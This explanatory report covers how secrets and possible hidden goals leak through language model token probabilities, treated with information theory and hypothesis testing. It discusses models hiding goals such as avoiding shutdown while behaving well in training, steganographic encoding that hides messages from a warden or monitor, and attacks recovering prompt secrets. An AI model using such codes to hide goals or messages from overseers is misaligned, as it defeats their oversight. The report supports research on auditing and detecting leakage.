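# How hidden information leaks through the token probabilities of language models

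## What does it mean for a model's output to leak hidden information?

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a list of probabilities. Those probabilities depend on all the text in the model's context and on what it learned in training, including facts that never appear in its output. A password in its instructions, a user's medical history or a preference acquired in training can therefore affect its choice of words even on an unrelated subject. An observer who collects enough of those words, or who sees the probabilities themselves, can sometimes infer the hidden fact. This is a privacy problem in computer security, but it might also help AI safety researchers detect a goal that a model never states.

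In this report, hidden information is a fact about a model's context, training or goals that its text does not state. The model's output leaks that information if the two are statistically dependent in a way that lets an observer use the output to guess the information better than chance. Even an observer who picks the right one of two equally likely secrets only 51% of the time over the long run has found leakage, though hardly a useful amount.

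### From context to next token

The pieces of text are called tokens. A model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary, which may hold tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The lecture notes for *COMS 4705*, a natural language processing course at Columbia University, explain that a finite list can cover an open-ended language because many tokens are fragments that combine into longer words.

At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

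$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The result is the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

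The program then selects a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same model with the same context produces the same string every time. Most chat systems instead use sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. In the textbook example, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely.

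Because softmax divides by a total, changing one logit changes every probability. Suppose some hidden fact adds 0.1 to the logit of "your" and leaves the other logits unchanged. The probability of "your" rises from 14.8% to 16.1%, and the probabilities of the other three words all fall a little. Nobody reading a single sentence would notice. The chosen token also joins the context for the next step, so if the hidden fact influences an early choice, that choice influences later ones.

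*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about decoder-only transformers, the usual kind of language model. With random initial weights and ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token, even if they differ only in text thousands of words earlier. The model computes its next prediction from that last state alone. Billions of comparisons on six models turned up no two prompts with the same state. Exceptions exist, but they have to be created deliberately, for instance by giving two vocabulary items identical internal representations or by rounding numbers coarsely. The theorem applies to the internal state rather than the next-token distribution, and it doesn't establish how much two states differ, so the difference could be as small as the ninth decimal place.

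Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and used two measures to compare the next-token distributions at increasing distances from the swap. KL divergence (defined below), which gives most weight to the most likely tokens, can decay to zero as the distance grows. The second measure, the number of bits that changed in the stored probabilities, still showed an effect of the swap. Much of the information a distribution retains about distant text is therefore in the probabilities of tokens the model would almost never produce, and someone who sees only the finished text will rarely see those tokens.

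### Where the information sits, and what an observer can see

The most studied source of hidden information is the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation that the user usually cannot see. Jurafsky and Martin mention a 1,700-word system prompt for Claude Opus 4. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) give the example of a financial assistant whose system prompt forbids any mention that the company is low on capital. When a user requests a report on something else, phrases about running out of money appear in it.

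User data is a second source of hidden information. Assistants that manage a person's affairs keep calendars, credentials, health records and bank details in context while they work. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) points out that these assistants routinely send what they write to third parties. Anyone who receives an email from such an assistant is therefore a possible observer.

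Traits and goals acquired in training are harder to locate because they are not stored as text. Training adjusts all the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns context into logits, whereas a prompt changes only what passes through them. A researcher studying a secret in a prompt can therefore swap one password for another and hold everything else fixed, but studying a trained-in trait requires comparing two models with different training, which may also differ in ways unrelated to the trait.

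What an observer can recover also depends on access, which comes at roughly three levels:

- **Sampled text.** The observer reads what the model writes and nothing more. Fairoze and colleagues work at this level, which is that of an ordinary customer. Their attacker is still far from ignorant, since it can query the same public model beforehand with secrets of its own choosing and learn how each one colours the output.
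- **Token probabilities.** Some services return these along with the text, often for only a handful of the likeliest tokens. The line between this level and the one above is porous. Morris and colleagues showed that if a service lets users add a bias to a token's logit, repeated queries can reconstruct probabilities that the service does not display.
- **Weights.** With a copy of the model, an observer can compute the probability of any text under any prompt. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, assume this much, and also that the observer knows the wording of the prompt around the secret, or something close to it. The attack is to insert each candidate secret in turn and check which makes the observed text most probable.

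A model's weights can help someone recover a secret in the prompt, even though the weights don't contain it. If the secret is a goal the model was trained to have, the weights do contain it, but in a form that nobody can simply read.

### Disclosure, leakage and steganography

A model discloses a secret openly when its text states the secret, paraphrases it or plainly implies it. Most privacy safeguards check for such disclosures, and current models are fairly good at avoiding them. In 160 direct attempts, the eight commercial models that Fairoze and colleagues tested never revealed their secret numbers.

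A model can leak information without stating it. Bhardwaj and colleagues put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked it for ten random even numbers. The numbers need not contain or resemble the PIN, but they come from slightly different distributions depending on which PIN is in the prompt, even though nobody designed a code. Different groups have called this effect "subliminal", "inadvertent" and "involuntary" leakage. It differs from subliminal learning, in which a second model picks up a trait by training on a first model's unrelated output. Here the observer only reads or scores the text, without training a copy of the model on it.

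There is no sharp line between leakage and disclosure. In one of the stories that Holtzman and West collected, the secret word was "violin" and the model described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant", with a bow on the shelf below. The word itself never appears, but most readers would guess it at once. A human reader could not guess the PIN from a list of even numbers. Both examples count as leakage under the definition above, but an observer needs common sense to identify the violin and a good deal of computation to recover the PIN.

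Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking content so that nobody notices it. The standard example is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in the early 1980s. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden's agents carry the letters, and the warden will pass on only what he can read in full and finds innocent. So the prisoners must hide a second meaning in a harmless-looking letter, for example by choosing between two equivalent phrases. Simmons called such a route a "subliminal channel", an earlier use of the adjective in "subliminal leakage".

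The setting has two prisoners who exchange letters, a sender with a hidden message and a receiver who knows how to extract it, and a warden they both want to fool. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, add the classical test of success, which is that the warden should be unable to tell letters with a hidden message from letters without one, even by using statistics. They also stress that the prisoners hide messages for a purpose, which is to get out of prison.

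The PIN experiment has almost none of these features. The model has no message to send and no partner to receive one, and no procedure keeps the numbers statistically close to innocent ones. Yet several writers use the word "steganography" for cases without intent. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a post on an AI alignment forum, applies it to models whose written reasoning, like the prisoners' letter, carries information that human readers cannot see. The post adds that this need not involve deception or active hiding. It proposes that because language offers many ways to express the same thought ("I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling"), training for better results may determine which one the model uses, in a way that happens to pass information along.

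Anwar and colleagues' own measure gives the usage some further support. Their steganographic gap is the difference between how useful a text is to a reader who can decode it and to an equally able reader who cannot. It doesn't depend on anyone's intention. If the task is to guess the PIN, a reader with Qwen3-8B's weights gains a lot from the list of numbers, while an equally able reader without them presumably gains much less. The weights act as a key, so on a literal reading of the measure, the list is steganographic.

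The word "steganography" still misleads in practice. An auditor may search for a code and a conspirator when there may be neither, and may expect the hidden content to be hard to spot, though the violin story is a counterexample. Using the word only for messages that someone or something has encoded for a receiver keeps leakage separate from the ability to encode messages on purpose, since a model could leak heavily without that ability.

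Fairoze and colleagues also tested an attack that falls between the categories. They planted instructions to make an assistant express a secret through a feature of its output chosen in advance. The attacker both designs the code and receives the message, which the model unwittingly carries. This is much closer to the example of the prisoners than to the list of even numbers, and the researchers keep its results separate from those on leaks that were already present.

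### Measuring the dependence

Three quantities from information theory measure, in bits, how much a hidden fact and a text depend on each other. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random choice:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A random four-digit PIN has an entropy of about 13.3 bits.

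Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a secret $S$ and a text $T$,

$$I(S;T) = H(S) - H(S \mid T)$$

where $H(S \mid T)$ is the average uncertainty about the secret that remains after reading the text. Leakage in the sense used here requires that this number be above zero. It can never exceed the entropy of the text, so a model that gives the same answer whatever its secret leaks nothing through that answer.

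KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a distribution $P$ produced the text and $Q$ is a rival explanation. The log ratio $\log(P(x)/Q(x))$ measures how strongly an observed token $x$ favours $P$ over $Q$, and is negative when the token favours $Q$. KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over tokens drawn from $P$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

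A model that can write only "big" or "large" illustrates all three. Suppose its prompt contains secret A or secret B with equal chance. Under A it writes "big" with probability 0.6 and "large" with probability 0.4, and under B these probabilities are reversed. Before any text appears, the uncertainty about the secret is 1 bit. If the model writes "big", the probability of A rises to 0.6, which leaves an entropy of 0.971 bits. "Large" would raise the probability of B by the same amount and leave the same entropy. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits, about a thirty-fourth of the 1 bit an observer needs to be certain.

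The KL divergence between the two distributions is larger than the mutual information. When A is the true secret, "big" favours A by log₂(0.6/0.4) = 0.585 bits and "large" counts against it by the same amount, so the average is 0.6 × 0.585 − 0.4 × 0.585 = 0.117 bits per token. Mutual information measures how much an observer with no prior knowledge learns about the secret from one token on average, while KL divergence measures how fast evidence for the true secret builds up against one particular rival. An observer who guesses the more likely secret after one token will be right 60% of the time.

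### The claim about hidden goals

The essay *Instrumental Goals and Hidden Codes in RLHF'd Language Models* proposes that a model's output can reveal hidden goals, a much more ambitious claim than that it can reveal secrets in the prompt. The concern is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer, might produce unwanted goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining influence over users. A model might then behave well in training and pursue those goals later. The essay maintains that even if such a model hides its goals in its internal representations, "they leak through token distributions".

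The essay gives an inequality about mutual information alongside the sentence, but no experiment. As empirical evidence, it lists models that agree with users who are wrong, models that lie in social deduction games, and safety training that clever prompts can get around. Those observations are relevant to whether models acquire bad habits or goals, but none involves measuring a token distribution. A longer paper, *Instrumental Goals and Latent Codes in Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025), represents the hidden goal as an extra term added to each token's logit in the softmax, much like the 0.1 added to "your" above. The paper assumes this term exists without specifying its size, and it only proposes experiments.

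Token probabilities probably depend to some degree on a model's goals, because two models with different goals have different weights, and different weights almost always give slightly different probabilities. It is much less clear whether anyone could infer the goal from the difference. An observer can try all 10,000 possible PINs, but nobody has a comparable list of goals, and two models' weights can differ for many reasons other than their goals. In the essay's scenario, the model also behaves in training exactly as its trainers wish, so its token probabilities on training prompts would be nearly the same as those of a model with no hidden goal. The claim therefore depends on how large the remaining difference is, and on whether an auditor knows which prompts would widen it.

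## How much hidden information can a text carry?

Alex Towell's essay *Instrumental Goals and Hidden Codes in RLHF'd Language Models* places one inequality beside its claim that hidden goals leak through token distributions. The inequality sets an upper limit on the mutual information between a model's goal and its output:

$$I(G;M \mid C) \le \min\{H(M \mid C),\ \log|\mathcal{V}|^L\}$$

Here $G$ is the hidden goal, $M$ the output, $C$ the context, $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary and $L$ the length of the output in tokens. The essay uses $H$ for both the goal and entropy, so we use $G$ for the goal to avoid confusion. Logarithms are to base 2, so information is measured in bits.

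The inequality is correct, but it leaves out the limit that usually matters most. It also gives only an upper bound on leakage, so it cannot show that any goal leaks.

### Deriving and correcting the bound

The bar before $C$ means that the observer already knows the context. If a prompt asks for a poem about the sea, the word "waves" tells this observer little about the model's goal, because the prompt is enough to explain it. Conditional mutual information is the average number of bits that the output adds to what the observer could already work out from the context. *Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Mixed-Integer Programs* (2023) gives the standard definition as a difference between two entropies. For a goal and a text it reads:

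$$I(G;M \mid C) = H(M \mid C) - H(M \mid G,C)$$

$H(M \mid C)$ measures how unpredictable the text is to someone who knows the prompt but not the goal, and $H(M \mid G,C)$ measures how unpredictable it is to someone who knows both. Entropy is never negative, so the difference between them cannot exceed $H(M \mid C)$, which gives the first term in the essay's bound.

The term $\log|\mathcal{V}|^L$ is the logarithm of the number of sequences a model can produce by picking $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$, if shorter outputs count as padded with end markers. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014) notes that the entropy of a variable never exceeds the logarithm of the number of values it can take, and equals it only when all the values are equally likely. $H(M \mid C)$ is therefore never larger than $\log|\mathcal{V}|^L$, so the minimum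 of the two is always $H(M \mid C)$. The counting term is useful only as a rough substitute when the text's entropy is unknown.

A more useful limit comes from the goal. Mutual information is symmetric, so the goal and the text can trade places in the definition:

$$I(G;M \mid C) = H(G \mid C) - H(G \mid M,C) \le H(G \mid C)$$

A text cannot teach an observer more about the goal than there was to learn. The corrected bound is

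$$0 \le I(G;M \mid C) \le \min\{H(G \mid C),\ H(M \mid C)\}$$

*The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026), a computer science paper on an unrelated problem, lists this among the standard properties of mutual information. If the observer has a list of $k$ possible goals, $H(G \mid C)$ is at most $\log k$.

A trained model's goal is fixed, so $H(G \mid C)$ measures the observer's uncertainty about that goal, which depends on the observer's prior beliefs. If the observer considers 1,000 goals equally likely, the entropy is about 10 bits. If an auditor instead thinks a model has a 99% chance of having no hidden goal, and spreads the other 1% evenly over 999 goals, the entropy is 0.18 bits. On average, the auditor can't learn more than that from any text. The average is low because in most audits there would be no hidden goal to find. If the model does have one of the 999 goals, the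 auditor needs about 16.6 bits of evidence from the text to become certain of it, because that goal started with a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000.

Mutual information measures how much information about the goal leaks, and $H(G \mid M,C)$, the uncertainty that remains after reading, is how much stays hidden. The essay's description of the mutual information as a bound on "what can be hidden" is therefore wrong. An upper limit on leakage guarantees some minimum secrecy. Showing that goals leak would require a lower limit above zero, and no such limit holds for every model, since a goal may have no effect on the answer to a given prompt.

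### Only variation that the goal explains counts

Because the leakage is the difference between the two entropies, text can vary a lot without revealing much about the model's goal. Suppose a model's sampled answers to a prompt have an entropy of 750 bits. If their distribution is the same under every possible goal, knowing the goal doesn't help to predict them, so both entropies are 750 bits and the leakage is zero. If knowing the goal lowers the entropy to 749 bits, the text carries one bit about the goal, and the other 749 bits come from random sampling.

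Text generated without randomness can still leak information. Under greedy decoding, the goal and the prompt together determine the text, so $H(M \mid G,C)$ is zero and the leakage equals $H(M \mid C)$. If each of 1,000 goals led to a different answer, a single answer would identify the goal, but if they all led to the same answer, it would reveal nothing. Similarly, Holtzman and West found no leakage in short jokes because models tended to repeat a few stock jokes whatever their secret was.

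### Putting numbers on the ceiling

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, so a text of 500 tokens (a few hundred English words) can carry at most about 8,300 bits. Reaching that limit would require every token to be equally likely at every step, which would produce gibberish. Readable text is far more predictable. If its entropy is 1.5 bits per token, 500 tokens can carry about 750 bits.

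Measurements suggest that 1.5 is a reasonable round figure, though the true value varies a lot with the model and the task. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so its base-2 logarithm is that entropy in bits. The paper estimated it from 50 sampled outputs per prompt, partly by using a long sampled text's negative log-probability divided by its length, which is close to the average entropy along that text.

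In one publicly released series of models, the branching factor for story writing was 4.05 before any tuning for conversation, 2.35 after training on example answers, and 2.17 after further training on human preferences. Overall, this is a drop from 2.0 to 1.1 bits per token. The effect can be much stronger in the opening tokens of an answer, where tuning sometimes cut the branching factor from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to about a quarter of a bit. If a tuned model nearly always opens with "Sure", that word can carry almost no hidden information.

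Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, report higher entropies for three older models that continued web text snippets. Their figures include the whole vocabulary, while Yang and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, which lowers the entropy somewhat.

| Text | Entropy per token (bits) | Ceiling for 500 tokens (bits) |
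|---|---|---|
| Every token equally likely, vocabulary of 100,000 | 16.6 | 8,300 |
| GPT-2, web text (Yan and Murawaki) | 5.9 | 2,900 |
| Llama-2-7b, web text (Yan and Murawaki) | 3.5 | 1,700 |
| Stories, before tuning (Yang and colleagues) | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| Assumed round figure | 1.5 | 750 |
| Stories, after preference tuning (Yang and colleagues) | 1.1 | 560 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, science exam questions at low temperature (Yang and colleagues) | 0.4 | 180 |

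The last column assumes that entropy per token stays constant, but it often changes. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as an output gets longer, because the tokens already written narrow what can plausibly follow. Unexpected context can raise it again. When they replaced the start of an output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined. In a small simulation of an agent, it also rose after a message that part of the agent's plan had failed. The ceiling therefore depends on the prompt and on events during the task as well as on the model.

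Each of these measurements comes from a model with fixed training, so strictly it estimates $H(M \mid G,C)$, the unpredictability that remains once the goal is known. The ceiling $H(M \mid C)$ instead averages over all the goals the observer considers possible. The two differ by exactly the leakage, which cannot exceed $H(G \mid C)$. With 1,000 candidate goals, the difference is at most 10 bits, which is too little to matter in a total of several hundred.

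An observer also needs only those 10 bits to identify one goal out of 1,000, which is little more than 1% of the 750 bits available. A list of goals is artificial, and a real goal might take a paragraph to describe, but even a 100-token description at 1.5 bits per token comes to only 150 bits. For most plausible secrets, $H(G \mid C)$ is therefore far smaller than $H(M \mid C)$, so $H(G \mid C)$, which the essay leaves out, sets the ceiling. If a goal stays hidden in a text of several hundred tokens, the text's limited capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

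### What a large state space does

Directly after the inequality, the essay adds that "with exponential state spaces, subtle biases encode substantial hidden information". This could mean the possible texts, the possible secrets or the model's possible internal states, but the essay doesn't specify which, and the size of each affects leakage differently.

The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are $10^{2500}$ sequences of 500 tokens. But capacity, the maximum amount of hidden information that a text of a given length can carry, depends on the logarithm of this number, so each extra token adds at most 16.6 bits. Doubling the length at most doubles this upper limit. Most of the possible sequences are also too improbable to matter. A text with 750 bits of entropy is as uncertain as a random pick from about $10^{226}$ equally likely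 texts, a tiny fraction of $10^{2500}$.

A subtle bias may carry very little information, however many texts are possible. Suppose a model chooses between two synonyms 500 times, and its goal shifts the probability of one synonym at each choice from 50% to either 51% or 49%. At each choice, half of the candidate goals shift the probability up and half shift it down. The $2^{500}$ possible texts have about 500 bits of entropy, but each choice carries only 0.0003 bits about the goal, and all 500 together carry at most 0.14 bits. To identify one goal out of 1,000, an observer would need at least 34,000 such choices. These figures depend on how far the goal shifts each probability and how many choices the observer sees, not on the number of possible texts.

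Just two possible texts can fully reveal whether a hidden fact is true, if the model answers "yes" whenever it is true and "no" whenever it is false. A large set of possible texts makes a large leak possible but does not guarantee one.

Doubling the number of possible secrets raises the maximum amount of information that could leak by only one bit. A larger set also makes the secret harder for an observer to identify. A text that carries 5 bits about the secret can narrow 32 equally likely candidates down to one, but with 1,000 candidates it would typically leave about 30.

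The model's internal state is far larger than either a secret or a single token. A state of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can take $2^{65{,}536}$ values, easily enough to hold a password, a medical history and much else. But a secret in the prompt can influence the next token only by way of that state, and this restricts what the token can carry. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) gives the rule, known as the data processing inequality. If $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then

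$$I(A;B) \ge I(A;C)$$

The token therefore cannot carry more information about the secret than the state does, and it may carry much less. The state can preserve a secret perfectly, as in Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, even when the secret barely changes the probability of any token. The inequality also applies to reading the text, so no analyst, however skilled, can recover more information about the secret than the text carries.

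### How much a deliberate message can carry

A deliberate message can use nearly all of a text's entropy, even if the sender has to keep the text statistically identical to text with no hidden message, while an unintended leak may use almost none.

Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, proved this for a simplified version of the prisoners' problem. In their model, innocent text is a series of symbols drawn independently from one known distribution, and text with a hidden message must have exactly the same distribution, the standard of security that Christian Cachin proposed. They define capacity as the highest number of message bits per symbol at which the receiver's chance of error can shrink to zero as the text gets longer. If the warden only reads the letters and the sender is free to compose them, the capacity is

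$$C = H(S)$$

where $S$ is one symbol of innocent text. Part of this result is familiar, because a text can never carry more than its entropy. The theorem adds that suitable codes can reach the limit. Ordinary sampling fills the entropy of a text with chance, and a hidden message can take the place of all that chance without altering how often any text appears. In the notation of the corrected bound, with the message in place of the goal, $H(M \mid C)$ keeps its usual value while $H(M \mid G,C)$ falls to nearly zero for a receiver who knows the code.

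The limit is lower if the sender can make only limited changes to an existing text, or if the warden can alter the message. Wang and Moulin work out the case of innocent text made of fair coin flips, where the full capacity is 1 bit per flip. If the sender receives an existing sequence and may change at most 10% of it, the capacity is 0.47 bits per flip. If the sender composes freely but the warden may change 10% of the symbols to disrupt any message, the capacity is 0.53 bits per flip.

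A more general statement covers messages and texts of any distribution. A coupling is a joint distribution of two variables that preserves the distribution of each. According to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024), a scheme for hiding messages is perfectly secure exactly when it corresponds to a coupling of message and text, and it carries the most information when the joint entropy of the coupling is as small as possible. This is because the mutual information between message and text equals the entropy of the message plus the entropy of the text minus their joint entropy. A perfectly secure scheme cannot change the first two terms, so it can increase the mutual information only by reducing the joint entropy.

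Words in a sentence depend on one another, so Wang and Moulin's limit may not apply to language. In *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, Ryabko and Ryabko (2008) reached the same entropy limit for sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, even when the sender doesn't know the probabilities. They also proved that the limit can be out of practical reach, because for some sources with very high entropy, any scheme that hides information in proportion to the length of the text must be exponentially complex. They thought human writing was probably such a source, since nobody had a simple model of its probabilities.

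Language models, however, compute the probability of every token they might write. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number of bits hidden in text from such a model cannot exceed the entropy of the visible strings. That entropy is never greater than the entropy of the underlying token sequences, because different sequences can produce the same string. For example, a reader cannot tell whether the model wrote "mistrust" as one token or two. The paper's method came close to this limit in tests on English and Chinese text.

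Yan and Murawaki have since hidden messages using essentially all of the token entropy. They proved that their method leaves the probability of each token unchanged, so the KL divergence between the distributions with and without a hidden message is zero at every step. They tested it by hiding random 128-bit messages in 1,000 texts from each of three models. On GPT-2 it hid 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98% of the entropy, so a message took about 22 tokens. The measured rates on the other two models were slightly above 100%, which they attribute to the limited number of samples. Earlier methods that also left the distribution unchanged used between 39% and 98% of the entropy in the same tests. Yan and Murawaki support the claim that their method uses all of the entropy with an approximate argument and these experiments, not a rigorous proof.

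The sender and receiver in this scheme share a secret key $K$. Without the key, the text reveals practically nothing about the message, so $I(G;M \mid C)$ is close to zero. For the receiver, who knows the key, the relevant quantity is $I(G;M \mid C,K)$, which can equal the whole entropy of the message. The amount of information in a text therefore depends on what its reader already knows, and a bound that conditions only on the prompt applies only to a reader without the key.

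These results assume a code that ties the choice of tokens to the message. When a model samples in the ordinary way, the same entropy comes from random numbers unrelated to its goal. A 500-token text with 750 bits of entropy could therefore carry anywhere from none to all of the 10 bits needed to identify which of 1,000 goals the model has.

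## How do small shifts in probability add up, and what does seeing the probabilities add?

Most tokens are nearly as likely with a given secret in the prompt as without it, so each token usually gives an observer only a little evidence about the secret. Statisticians have a standard way to add up this evidence, and the less each token provides, the longer it takes to identify the secret. An observer who also sees the model's probabilities can often identify it from far fewer tokens.

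### Adding up evidence

Suppose an observer has two hypotheses about a model: $H_1$, that its prompt contains a particular secret, and $H_0$, that it doesn't. Each hypothesis gives any text $x$ a probability. The likelihood ratio $P_1(x)/P_0(x)$ is the factor by which the text should change the observer's odds. If a text is three times as probable under $H_1$, odds of 1 to 2 become 3 to 2. Independent observations multiply the odds one after another, so the logarithms of their factors add:

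$$\log\frac{P_1(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P_0(x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_1(x_i)}{P_0(x_i)}$$

Turing (2015) used this sum to find cipher keys in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that Britain declassified decades later. He counted evidence in decibans, where adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. In his introductory example, the odds that a man died of heart failure start at 1 to 4. By Turing's invented statistics, dying in bed adds 4.3 decibans, having a father who died of heart failure adds 3.8, and having a bedroom on the ground floor adds 10. Together, these facts raise the odds to about 16 to 1 in favour.

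The likelihood ratio test accepts $H_1$ when the sum passes a chosen threshold. No other test makes fewer errors on the same data, a classical result that *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) starts from. If $H_1$ is true, the average of each term in the sum is, by definition, the KL divergence $D(P_1\,\|\,P_0)$. After $n$ observations the sum therefore averages $nD$, so an observer who starts at even odds needs about $(\log R)/D$ observations to reach odds of $R$ to 1.

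### A token that moves from 10% to 12%

Suppose the secret raises the probability of one token from 0.10 to 0.12 on every occasion when the model might use it. Each appearance of the token multiplies the odds by 1.2, which adds 0.182 to the sum in natural logarithms. (The unit is then the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Each occasion without the token multiplies the odds by 0.88/0.90 and takes away 0.022 nats. If the secret is there, the average gain is

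$$0.12\ln\frac{0.12}{0.10} + 0.88\ln\frac{0.88}{0.90} \approx 0.0021 \text{ nats}$$

Each occasion provides, on average, less than a hundredth of a deciban, Turing's unit of evidence. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require 6.9 nats, or about 3,300 independent occasions. Over that many occasions, the token would appear on average about 396 times with the secret and 330 times without it.

The figure of 3,300 occasions is an average, and results vary widely between observers. After that many occasions, the standard deviation of the sum is about 3.8 nats, so two thirds of observers would hold odds between 20 to 1 and 50,000 to 1, and about one in thirty would have evidence pointing the wrong way. An observer who wants a 95% chance of reaching 1,000 to 1 would need nearly 8,000 occasions.

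If the secret raises the probability to 0.14 instead, the divergence is 0.0080 nats and 1,000 to 1 takes about 860 occasions. Doubling the shift cuts the work almost to a quarter because, for a small shift $\delta$ from a probability $p$,

$$D \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The square arises because a larger shift both makes each appearance of the token stronger evidence and makes the token appear more often. Small shifts therefore take many occasions to detect. A shift from 0.100 to 0.102 would take about 310,000.

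A shift of the same size is better evidence when the token is rare. If a secret raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.021, also a shift of two percentage points, about 160 occasions are enough to detect it. This is one reason a strange word in a text can reveal more than a slight change in how often common words appear.

### Choosing among many candidates

An observer may want to know which of 1,000 initially equally likely secrets is in the prompt. For the true secret to end up 1,000 times as probable as the other 999 combined, it must become about a million times as probable as each of them. That takes 13.8 nats of evidence, twice the earlier figure, or about 6,600 occasions at 0.0021 nats each. With a million candidates, it would take about 9,900 occasions. These estimates are low, because with so many rivals a few will match the observations better than average by chance.

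Large searches are possible because the number of observations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. *Compressed Hypothesis Testing* (2016), which covers finding a few abnormal variables among many, bounds the chance of choosing wrongly by the number of candidates times a term that halves after every fixed number of observations. Multiplying the candidates by ten therefore adds a fixed number of observations to keep the same bound. Turing worked this way on the Vigenère cipher, scoring each of 26 possible keys for a column of letters, and the same procedure can score all 10,000 four-digit PINs.

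*Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (2026) restates a known theorem that the two candidates hardest to tell apart determine how fast the error rate falls in the long run, whatever the observer believed at the start. For example, if two PINs affect a model's output almost identically, an observer may quickly rule out the other 9,998 but still be unable to choose between those two.

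### Dependent tokens and wrong models

The worked example assumes that the occasions are independent, but tokens in a text depend on one another. Suppose a secret raises the chance that a model opens a story with the name "Elena" from 0.10 to 0.12, and that the model then reuses whatever name it chose. A story that mentions Elena twenty times contains only one piece of evidence, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. An observer who treated the twenty mentions as independent would multiply twenty factors of 1.2 together and get odds of 38 to 1.

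The remedy is to judge each token against the text before it:

$$\log\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{P_1(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

where $x_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. After the first "Elena", both hypotheses predict the name equally well, so later mentions add nothing. KL divergence splits up in the same way, by a chain rule that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) sets out. The divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the texts the model might have written so far.

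Anyone with the weights can calculate this sum. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) does so for two versions of a model. It samples replies from one version and runs each reply once through the other to get its token probabilities. It then adds up the differences in log-probability within each reply and averages over replies to estimate the KL divergence. An observer who has only word counts can't make the correction, and would do better to collect many short, separate replies than one long one.

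A wrong model of the source is a more serious problem, because more data doesn't help. In the example of the token at 0.10 or 0.12, suppose the company running the model has updated it, and the token now appears 11.5% of the time with no secret in the prompt. The observer still believes this rate is 10%. Each occasion now adds an average of 0.0011 nats of evidence for a secret that doesn't exist, and after about 6,400 occasions the observer will put the odds of a secret at 1,000 to 1. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves more generally that when none of the observer's candidates is true, belief concentrates on whichever is closest to the truth in KL divergence.

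Turing imagined three messages that all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th, and calculated odds of about 60 to 1 that the cipher has a rule requiring those letters. He called the argument partly fallacious because it allowed only for a rule or pure chance. The letters might be fixed for that day alone, for example, or the cipher might permit four pairs of letters in those places. He advised codebreakers to remember "the possibility of there being other theories not yet suggested". An auditor who compares one suspected goal only with no goal faces the same problem. A high likelihood ratio shows that the suspected goal predicts the text better than no goal does, but some third cause may predict it better still.

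### Seeing the probabilities

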